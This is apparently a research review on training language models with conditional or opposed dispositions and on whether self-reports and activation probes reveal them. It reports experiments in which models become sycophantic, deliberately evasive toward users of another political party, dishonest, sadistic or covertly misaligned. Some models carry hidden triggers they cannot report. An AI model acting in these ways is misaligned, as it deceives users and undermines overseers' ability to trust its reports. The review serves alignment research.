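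A token with a defined meaning can extend to cases that the developer did not include. Documents about rogue AIs and malicious users reduced harmful advice on medicine and money even though they did not focus on such advice. A random string has no meaning from which the model could infer that the unfiltered mode is only for dangerous questions, and the XSTest results suggest that the examples did not fully teach this either. But a defined meaning also gives the token synonyms, which bring back the problem that the new token was supposed to avoid.

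Only O'Brien and colleagues compared a token with a sentence. Their inoculation prompt asked for harmful advice in 64 wordings, a precaution that *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* had recommended. After SFT, the prompt led to less harmful advice on the risky topics than the token did, and to similar results on the broader tests. Writing in capitals and in verse also carried over better with the prompt. But they did not test the inoculated model with prompts resembling its training sentences, so the comparison doesn't show whether the token or the prompt separates the behaviours more sharply.

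## Whether a trained contrast spreads to new topics and other values

A sentence or a token can directly specify which disposition the model should show, but the condition can also be a relation between two pieces of text, neither of which is enough alone. In an informal, unreviewed project from late 2025, a small team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to treat users well if they shared its stated tastes and badly if they didn't. The team trained it on tastes in fruit, a harmless subject, to see whether the behavior would spread to subjects such as politics.

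### Agreeing with users who like the same fruit

In the first experiment, the system prompt gave the model a favourite fruit, such as lime. The user's message included an opinion about that fruit alongside an unrelated question. For example, a researcher might mention that she loves lime, describe her work on chatbots and ask whether the model agrees with a claim about her field. The target answer agreed with her about the claim if she liked lime and disagreed with her if she disliked it.

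The training set had about 4,000 examples, half agreeing with the user and half opposing. The team also balanced the two subjects of the questions (politics and language-processing research) and the letter of the correct option, because models from earlier runs had learned habits such as always arguing for B. When Qwen wrote the training answers, 95.4% were usable if it had to agree with a political opinion, but only 39.0% if it had to disagree with an opinion about research. Without a correction, the subject of a question would have partly predicted whether the model should agree with the user.

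The trained model did well on 40 held-out questions of the same kind. The team then replaced the fruit with film genres and the questions with philosophical ones, using 100 questions for users with matching tastes and 100 for users with opposing tastes. Averaged over three random seeds, the trained model's rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the untrained model's for either group. Because the team changed the tastes and the questions together, the result doesn't show which change caused the failure.

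In another run, only 25% of the training answers agreed with the user, so a model could match the other 75% by always disagreeing, whatever the user's opinion of fruit. The model did not learn the distinction even on the training topics, and it disagreed more with both groups of users. On the philosophy questions, agreement fell from 83.5% to 69.0% for users with matching tastes and from 72.0% to 67.0% for users with opposing ones, which shrank the gap between the groups from 11.5 points to 2.

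### Why a relation is harder than a label

A model needs to detect one feature of its input to follow a label such as "You avoid risk". Here it has to find two opinions, recognise that they concern the same thing and compare them. The table shows the right behaviour for each combination.

| | User likes lime | User dislikes lime |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt likes lime** | agree | oppose |
| **System prompt dislikes lime** | oppose | agree |

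Let m be +1 if the system prompt says the model likes lime and −1 if it says the model dislikes it, and let u represent the user's opinion in the same way. Suppose the model computes am + bu + c and agrees when the total is positive. The two "agree" cells require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two "oppose" cells require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which give c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both, so the model has to compute something like the product mu. Neural networks can do this, but when all four cells are equally common, neither opinion alone predicts the answer, so learning half of the rule doesn't help.

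If the four cells of the table are unequal in size, a model can learn shortcuts. An even overall split between agreeing and opposing answers only stops it from always agreeing or always opposing. Each column also needs equal numbers of both answers so that the model can't rely on the user's opinion alone, and each row needs them so that it can't rely on the system prompt alone. Four equal cells meet all these requirements if the same questions and wordings appear in each.

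The fruit data appear to include only system prompts that praise the fruit. The team describes one list of these prompts and two lists of user remarks, one praising the fruit and one criticising it. A model could therefore ignore the system prompt and oppose any user who sounds unhappy about fruit. The 50/50 balance does not prevent this, but adding system prompts that express dislike of the fruit would.

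However, the film test used the same templates, so the shortcut would have worked there too. Even a rule as simple as "oppose users who dislike things" evidently did not transfer to films and philosophy. The model may have tied its behaviour to the training topics, as the models trained on poisoned fish recipes responded to marine cues. Either way, the failure is weak evidence about whether a model can learn to compare two opinions, because the training data never required it to.

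### Helping users who share a view

In the second experiment, the model answered exam questions from MMLU. The system prompt now contained both the model's taste in fruit and a description of the user. The target answer was helpful if their tastes matched and evasive if they conflicted. A third group of prompts described the user without mentioning fruit, for example as a software engineer who enjoys hiking, and its target answers were also helpful. In total, there were 6,000 helpful and 6,000 evasive examples.

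The team then replaced fruit with political parties. They read sample answers instead of measuring rates, and concluded that the evasive behaviour carried over weakly. In one sample, the system prompt made the model a strong supporter of the Democratic Party and the user a Republican. When asked for the smallest prime number that ends in 5, the model considered the correct option but said it didn't know. The model did not become evasive when the system prompt mentioned only things that people associate with Republicans.

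The model may have failed to infer the user's party from these hints, or it may have inferred the party without comparing it with its own. The team could have found out which by asking the model to guess the user's party. The sample with explicit labels is also ambiguous, since a model that became evasive whenever it saw the word "Republican" would give the same answer. The team could have tested this by swapping the parties and counting the answers for all four pairings of model and user party.

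These results fit Wang and colleagues' finding that training on one pair of values transferred poorly to others. But they concern only whether a contrast carries over. A model that fails to apply a contrast to a new topic may still change in other ways.

### Training one value at a time

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by training models on single values, with no condition in the training data. They pooled four public sets of preference pairs and had a language model list the values expressed in each answer. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it, and used DPO to train eight open models of 8 to 13 billion weights to prefer that answer. The number of pairs per value ranged from 637 for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

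If the value appeared in the answer that people or an AI judge had originally rejected, Arora and colleagues reversed the pair. They reversed about half of the pairs for 13 of the values, and more than 60% for deception and violence. Training therefore did not simply reward the answers that the original judges had preferred. Unlike Gallego, they used each pair in only one direction.

Each model then wrote 6,360 pieces on political issues. The table shows how often the target value appeared in them, averaged over the 15 values. The prompt was a system prompt, used at test time, that asked for the target value.

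| Models | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.4–1.9% | 1.2–1.9% | 5.4–10.5% | 18.7–27.4% |
| Five models with chat training | 2.7–3.0% | 16.2–53.8% | 3.9–4.5% | 21.5–56.4% |

For the models with chat training, most of the increase in the rate came from the system prompt. Adding DPO to the prompt raised the rate by only another 2.6 to 5.9 points. Arora and colleagues measured most of the side effects with training and prompt together and compared the results with the original model, so the prompt could have caused much of the change.

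Training on some values also led models to express related ones. Models trained on creativity often expressed innovation, those trained on justice expressed fairness, and those trained on honesty expressed respect and transparency. After training on deception, however, the chat models most often expressed the contrasting values of transparency, accountability and understanding. Arora and colleagues attribute this to earlier safety training.

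That is weak evidence that training on one value strengthens its opposite. Deception itself was not among the five values these models expressed most often, so the training and prompt probably had not changed them much. Understanding was also in the top five for 11 of the 15 trained values, so it may be common in essays on political issues.

The effects on safety are harder to dismiss. Arora and colleagues gave the models harmful instructions from AdvBench and counted refusals. On average across the models, training on empathy, honesty, legality or privacy increased refusals, while training on violence or deception reduced them. Training on creativity reduced them even more. The paper doesn't explain this, but one possible cause is that refusals are rarely creative, so when a pair contains a story and a refusal, rewarding creativity also penalises refusing.

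Training on each of the 15 values, including legality and privacy, led to more empathetic language and more validation of the user. Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic. The effect could also come from something else the values shared, such as DPO on these datasets or a prompt that asks the model to express a value. A model trained on randomly ordered pairs would have helped to separate these causes. Also, the test measured validating language, which a model can use without agreeing with false statements.

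### Warm and cold answers to the same questions

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured agreement with false statements directly, and their training data are close to a contrastive pair. They took real chatbot conversations, had the replies rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on them with SFT. They also trained three of the models on cold versions of the replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral.

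Training for warmth increased the rate of wrong answers to factual and medical questions by 7.43 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Accuracy therefore depended on the style, although nobody had asked for inaccurate answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model learns the two habits together from human text.

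They acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, but length alone doesn't explain the result, since adjusting for it only reduced the average increase in errors to 6.99 points. Prompts can have a similar effect without training. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a system prompt asking for warmth raised errors by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs.

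Arora and colleagues found almost no change on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, even after training on empathy. They contrast this with the warmth study, but four of the five warm models in that study also kept roughly their original MMLU scores. The warm models' errors appeared on other questions, especially when a user was sad or mistaken, and Arora and colleagues did not test their models on users with false beliefs.

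### Predicting which values will move

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the side effects of training a model on a value can be predicted from the value's meaning. They used values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, using both DPO and SFT. They then measured how each trained model's behaviour changed on 66 values, in scenarios where two values recommended different actions.

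Let a be the original model's score on some value, between 0 and 1, and a′ its score after training on another value. The spill-over is

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same
- (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.5, because training closed half of the gap to 1. A score of −1 means the trained model never acts on the value.

The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how much training on one would spill over to the other (Spearman's ρ = 0.05). Liu and colleagues also compared values by the difference between a model's activations on answers that supported each value and on answers that opposed it. The best of these measures reached 0.45, which still leaves much of the pattern unexplained. The highest possible figure was about 0.89, because a similarity score is the same in both directions, while spill-over can be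 stronger in one direction than the other.

### What this means for paired training

All three studies of value training changed a model in one direction at a time, so none shows directly what happens when one model learns both sides of a pair, though the loss gives some guidance. With reversed DPO pairs, the loss depends only on differences between the two answers, so shared features cancel out and any feature found in only one answer becomes part of what the condition controls. If the warm and cold replies were used as a pair, the prompt for warmth would probably also make the model more willing to confirm a user's mistakes. SFT on both sides, as in PFT, has the same problem and also teaches whatever the answers have in common.

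In the job example, the answers that recommend the start-up might also be more encouraging and less careful about facts than the other adviser's answers. The instruction "You embrace risk" could then make the model less accurate on questions that involve no risk. A balanced set of scenarios would not prevent this, because the unwanted difference is in the answers.

Both Gallego and Wang et al. report general test scores for each trained model, but these scores would not show whether accuracy differs between the model's two conditions. A developer could check by asking the same factual questions under both conditions, with and without the user stating a false belief, and comparing the errors.

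## What self-reports and activations show about separation

A model's answers can't show whether its two dispositions are separate inside it, so some researchers have asked fine-tuned models to describe themselves, and others have recorded activations while a model makes a choice. Activations give stronger evidence, but most of this work concerns models with a single trained disposition or models prompted to adopt a persona.

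### Asking a model what it was trained to do

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option. The training answers always took the same side, for example preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one, and no example labelled either option as risky. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), such a model answered "Risk-seeking" when the researchers later asked how it was predisposed to choose between two lotteries.

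That paper concludes that the model must have used privileged access to its own internals. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is more careful, pointing out that training a model to take risks might also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking. In that case the description would be true, but the model wouldn't have observed anything about itself.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind PFT, found support for the more cautious reading in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and found that a LoRA adapter on a single layer worked as well as adapters on every layer. They then examined the vectors the adapter added to the activations for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.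 Nearly all of the vectors lay along the same line, so the adapter was doing almost the same thing whatever the text was about.

A single steering vector, trained from scratch with no adapter, produced self-reports that were at least as accurate. The vector extracted from the model trained to play safe also raised the scores of words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and of words for reduction in several other languages. The model's choices and self-descriptions therefore agree because the same change to the activations can push it towards the safe lottery and, when somebody asks, towards the word "cautious".

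Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reduced the adapter to the smallest possible size, rank 1 on one layer. A Gemma-2 model with 9 billion weights still described its preference for risk correctly every time. A larger Qwen model trained on insecure code described that habit correctly 85% of the time. The vectors for the two habits were almost unrelated, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19, and adding the vector for one habit rarely made a model describe itself as having the other. The researchers conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain.

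Their questions are a weak test, though. One is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", answered in one word, and a vector that merely made the word "risk" more likely would pass. Such answers are better evidence about what the vector contains than about what the model knows.

### One vector behind two policies

Another task from *Tell me about yourself* is closer to giving one model opposing dispositions. The model learns to take risks when a trigger appears in its system prompt and to play safe otherwise. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma on this task with four different triggers, and it chose correctly on nearly all new examples. But it could not report that it had such a trigger, and it answered questions about this less accurately than the original model. The models in *Tell me about yourself* had done better.

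A model can thus switch between policies while its self-description doesn't reflect the switch at all. This Gemma model separated the two policies almost perfectly, but it would have misled a developer who asked whether some phrase changed its attitude to risk.

Wang, Engels and colleagues could produce the whole conditional behaviour by adding one fixed vector at the last token before the answer. They added the same vector whether or not the trigger was present, so the vector itself does not encode the condition.

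They suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model computes a query vector q at the current token and a key vector k at each earlier token, and it takes more information from tokens where q·k is high. The added vector changes q to q + Δq, which adds Δq·k to the match with each earlier token. If Δq lines up with the trigger's key and the information at the trigger already points towards risk, the added vector will make the model take in that information when the trigger is present and will have little effect otherwise.

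As a check, they restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, and the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it shows how two opposed policies could arise without separate mechanisms, because training may only need to make an existing pathway respond to a cue.

### A hundred sets of preferences in one model

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each on the choices of 100 invented agents. Each agent had random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes of something they were buying. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats and might care a great deal about ceiling height and dislike a large floor area, while Thor was choosing between refrigerators. The training data included 50 choices by each agent but never stated the weights.

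The weights the models had learned, estimated from new choices, correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing as a given agent, the models reported weights that correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations for the original models were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

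These self-reports are much more detailed than a single word, and because the weights were random, the model could not have got them right by relying on stereotypes of the agents. But each agent made only one kind of purchase, so a model could have stored the preferences by product and ignored the names. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a model keeps opposed preferences apart. A stricter test would give Macbeth and Thor opposite weights for the same flats and check whether one agent's reported weights drifted towards the other's.

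### When self-reports describe assistants in general

Self-reports are much less accurate for behaviour that has not just been trained into a model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.04.

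Showing the models the exact test questions raised the figure to 0.24, but the same models did just as well (0.28) when they predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". Asking about "you" instead mainly made the answers more flattering. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better than either, at 0.35.

This is compatible with the experiments on risk, because the researchers there had trained one strong, consistent habit, and a general idea of how assistants behave would not lead a model to call itself risk-seeking. But a model trained on opposed dispositions might answer questions about itself from that general idea, and it would then probably describe the cautious disposition whichever one is active. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how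 it had behaved before the fine-tuning.

Training an adapter to draw out self-reports has given uneven results. An "introspection adapter" is a LoRA adapter that researchers train on many models with known hidden behaviours and then attach to a new model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested one on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The rate of correct reports ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 across the versions.

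Self-reports are also harder to interpret when the condition is written in the prompt, because a model that describes itself as careful after the system prompt "You avoid risk" may only be repeating the prompt. Asking the model what it would do under the condition that is absent is more informative, and Gemma failed that test.

### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used choices and activations instead of descriptions. They showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a short story, and recorded which one it chose to complete. From many such choices among 6,000 tasks they estimated a *utility* for each task, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, in which a task's appeal varies randomly around its utility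 μ with a spread s. The chance of choosing task i over task j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, much as σ does in the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted utilities are those that make the recorded choices most likely. Their zero point and scale are arbitrary, so comparisons between personas rely on correlations.

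A *linear probe* predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Here the prediction is w·x + b, where x is the activation vector at the token that ends the user's message. Gilg and colleagues fitted w and b by regression on 4,000 tasks. On 1,000 new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867. When they held out a whole topic from training, the correlation was still 0.834.

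A probe might score well just by detecting what a task is about. To check this, a second probe was trained on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which represents a task's content but not Gemma's attitude to it. The second probe did worse than the first, and the gap was larger on held-out topics.

Even a very accurate probe may pick up something the model never uses. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the *preference vector*, w, affects choices by adding it to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it from those on the other's. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical activation size, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Unlike in contrastive activation addition, which pushes a whole answer one way, the effect here depends on which task receives the vector, so a general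 preference for certain words can't explain it.

### The same direction under an evil persona

They then gave Gemma persona prompts. The most extreme describes Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds helpful work disgusting. Under this prompt, the model's utilities correlated at −0.146 with those of the Assistant, the default persona when there is no persona prompt. If the probe tracked only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions for Kross should have correlated with his utilities at near or below zero. The actual correlation was +0.243.

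A second test held the requests fixed. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics, supplied a compliant answer to each as if the model had written it, and applied the probe at the end of the answer. Harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than benign ones with the Assistant and 1.15 higher with Kross.

Some of this change may come from the text of the prompt alone. The probe on the text-embedding model moved about two fifths as far in the same direction, from −3.23 to −1.01, but did not change sign. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the answer. The gap between harmful and benign shrank without reversing at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

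Steering gave the most consistent results. Across six personas, the Assistant's preference vector moved the average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to 0.95. It could make Kross choose the helpful task, which suggests that the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

On open-ended questions, adding the vector made Kross more evil, with a judge's rating rising from 3.14 to 4.9 on questions about himself. The Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every strength. The direction therefore seems to represent something like how much the current persona favours a task, rather than evil or helpfulness as such, and the prompt seems to change which tasks score highly on it.

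If the two career advisers worked this way, "stay" would score highly on the shared direction after the cautious instruction, and "go" would score highly after the bold one. The dispositions would differ in what feeds into the direction, so a developer who examined only the direction would find a single preference mechanism used by both dispositions.

### How much the personas share

The sharing is partial. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. Probe predictions also reflect the preferences of the persona used for training. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one persona and applied it to another, for all 30 ordered pairs of the six prompted personas. The predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the utilities of the active persona and at 0.674 with those of the training persona. A probe trained on Macbeth and applied to Thor's activations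 would therefore tend to predict Macbeth's preferences better than Thor's.

With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, training the probe on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. The model therefore contains more information about preferences that is shared across personas than a probe trained on one persona detects.

There was no sign that the Assistant's preferences underlie those of the other personas. With the training persona and the active persona accounted for, what remained of the predictions resembled the Assistant's preferences no more than those of several other personas. This is evidence against the view that every persona is a mask over one fixed set of preferences.

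Adding the vector can control Gemma's choices, but the model can evidently choose without it. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices than removing this one did. A second direction, found after removing the first, tracked the preferences of various personas almost as well. A third tracked some personas' preferences but did poorly on prompts that reversed the model's usual preferences.

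### Characters trained into the weights

A persona prompt doesn't change the weights, so sharing between prompted personas is not very surprising. Training does change them, and might build a new preference mechanism. Two appendices by Gilg and colleagues examine this possibility, and their results suggest different answers.

The more encouraging one uses characters that Maiya and colleagues had trained into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, including sarcastic, remorseful, impulsive, sycophantic, poetic and loving versions, plus a misaligned one that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. (The text gives a total of eleven characters besides the misaligned one but lists only ten.) Each character is a separate copy of the model with the adapter merged into its weights and needs no persona prompt.

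Gilg and colleagues estimated each character's utilities on 1,000 tasks. They trained a probe on the original Instruct model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to every character. The baseline was again the correlation between the character's utilities and the original model's, which measures how well one could predict the character's utilities by assuming they were the same as the original model's. The probe beat this baseline for every character when they chose the best of five layers for each.

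Most of those wins are weaker evidence than they seem. The probe's score is the best of five layers, while the comparison figure is a single result. Noise also favours the probe, because errors in two sets of estimated utilities lower the comparison figure, while errors in only one set lower the probe's score. Suppose a character has exactly the original model's tastes, and two separate estimates of those tastes correlate at 0.7. The comparison figure is then 0.7. A probe whose predictions correlate at 0.9 with the true utilities would score 0.9 × √0.7, or about 0.75, and win without detecting anything about the character.

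The misaligned character is the important case, however, because noise cannot turn a negative correlation into a positive one. That character's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's, but Gilg and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.25 for the probe's predictions. This is almost the same as the result for Kross, except that here the disposition is in the weights.

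The other appendix reports that probes failed to transfer between the Assistant and a sadist, which was made by fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, half of them sadistic answers and half harmful medical or financial advice. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs and kept its general abilities. A probe trained on the sadist predicted its preferences fairly well (0.71), but the Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 on the Assistant.

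| Persona | Model | How the model acquired it | Correlation of its utilities with the default model's | Correlation of the default model's probe with its utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damien Kross | Gemma-3-27B | Prompt | −0.146 | 0.243 |
| Misaligned adviser | Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA fine-tuning | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Sadist | Qwen-3.5-122B | SFT (recorded with a persona prompt) | not reported | −0.10 |

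Gilg and colleagues think SFT may have given the sadist preferences that are at least partly separate from the Assistant's. The missing figure in the table makes this hard to judge. The sadist's preferences by topic were roughly the reverse of the Assistant's. If their utilities correlated at −0.5, for example, then −0.10 would beat the comparison, as the other results did. The researchers also did not test a prompted sadist on the same Qwen model, so the failure could come from the model rather than the training.

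Qwen's probe was slightly more accurate than Gemma's, but in a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, adding the vector changed Qwen's chance of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues mention that a smaller model may have to use shared directions for different personas, while a larger one can keep them apart. That would matter a great deal for separation, but two results from one large model aren't enough to establish it.

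Each of these characters was also trained in a separate copy of a model. Every copy starts fine-tuning from the same weights, so it could easily inherit the original preference vector. Neither appendix includes a test of a single set of weights trained on both sides of a conflict.

### Training a transformation that can run backwards

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) aims for a shared mechanism. One set of learned changes should make a model more honest when an operator gives a number, α, one sign, and less honest when the operator reverses the sign. The condition is therefore a number outside the text.

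The training data consist of 800 pairs of unfinished prompts. The two prompts in a pair are identical except that one says "You are honest" and the other "You are dishonest". Clark stops each prompt before the model answers, so the data include neither the target answers used in PFT nor the preferred answers used in DPO. Clark reasons that the two answers would differ if the model continued, so the activations at the last token must already contain some of the information that determines which answer it gives.

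The method changes the weight matrices that write into the model's main stream of activations. A standard factorisation expresses most of such a matrix as U S Vᵀ, where V holds a set of input directions, U the matching output directions and S the strength of each connection. Training learns an adjustment ΔS to the strengths and a rotation R of the input directions:

W′(α) = U (S + αΔS) R(α) Vᵀ + W_rest

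W_rest is the part of the matrix that stays fixed. Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and reversing α reverses both the adjustment and the rotation.

For the loss, let d be the difference between the activations after the honest and the dishonest prompt in the original model. Let δ₊ be the change in that difference when α = +1, and δ₋ the change when α = −1. The central quantity is

a = cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d) × k

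where k lies between 0 and 1 and falls if the changes stray into directions unrelated to the contrast. The loss falls as a becomes more negative. If δ₊ has a cosine of 0.8 with d and δ₋ has −0.8, then a = −0.64 when k = 1. If both settings push the same way, a is +0.64 and the loss is higher.

Swapping the two signs leaves a unchanged, so training can't determine which sign means "honest". Clark identifies it afterwards with a small labelled set. The quantity also describes only the gap between the two prompts, not the position of either. A model could lower the loss by reacting more strongly to the words "honest" and "dishonest" at one setting than at the other, so the setting's effect on questions that mention neither word needs a separate test.

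Two penalties limit the damage from the intervention. One restricts how much probability the intervention may move between possible next tokens. The limit is 0.3√(H + 0.1), where H is the entropy of the original model's next-token prediction. This is about 9% when the model is certain (H = 0) and 31% when H is 1. The other requires the relative probability of the two sides' outputs to rise when α has one sign and fall when it has the other.

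### What reversing the sign did

Clark tested the method on 1,360 yes-or-no questions about everyday moral dilemmas, none of which used the training prompts. He compared it with prompting the model to be honest or dishonest. He also added 40 control questions, on arithmetic and matters such as a favourite colour, whose answers honesty should not affect. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed between the two settings.

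| Model | Method | Honesty, intended direction | Honesty, wrong direction | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | AntiPaSTO | 29.9 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Prompting | 10.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | AntiPaSTO | 51.2 | 8.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Prompting | 33.9 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AntiPaSTO | 12.9 | 3.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 31.5 | 20.7 | 34.2 |

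Reversing the sign changed answers in the intended direction much more often than in the wrong one. On Gemma-3-1B, though, about two thirds of the answers to honesty questions were the same at both settings, and nearly half of the control answers changed. Prompting produced fewer intended changes and changed fewer control answers. It also changed slightly fewer control answers for each intended change.

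Clark's main result, a score 6.9 times that of prompting, combines the honesty and control results for this model. The score was 2.4 times that of more elaborate prompts written by GPT-4o-mini. The results for the two larger models in the table are the best from a limited search over settings, and most random starting points on large models failed. Even with that search, the method did not work well on Llama.

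The detailed scores for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, raise doubts about what the axis represents. Prompting failed on this model because the honest and dishonest prompts produced the same average score. With AntiPaSTO, increasing α from −1 to +1 raised the score on honesty questions from −0.2 to 0.6. It also raised the control scores, from 1.4 to 3.0 on arbitrary preferences and from −0.3 to 0.7 on arithmetic. Both rose more than the honesty score, so much of the effect may be a general shift in how the model answers this type of question.

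An example meant to show smooth control has a similar problem. The user is late for work after a party and asks whether to tell the boss a white lie. The scores for lying were 1.125 at α = −1, 0.625 at 0 (the original model) and 1.000 at +1. Both −1 and +1 raised the score, so the changes were not monotonic, although Clark describes them that way. The model recommended the lie every time.
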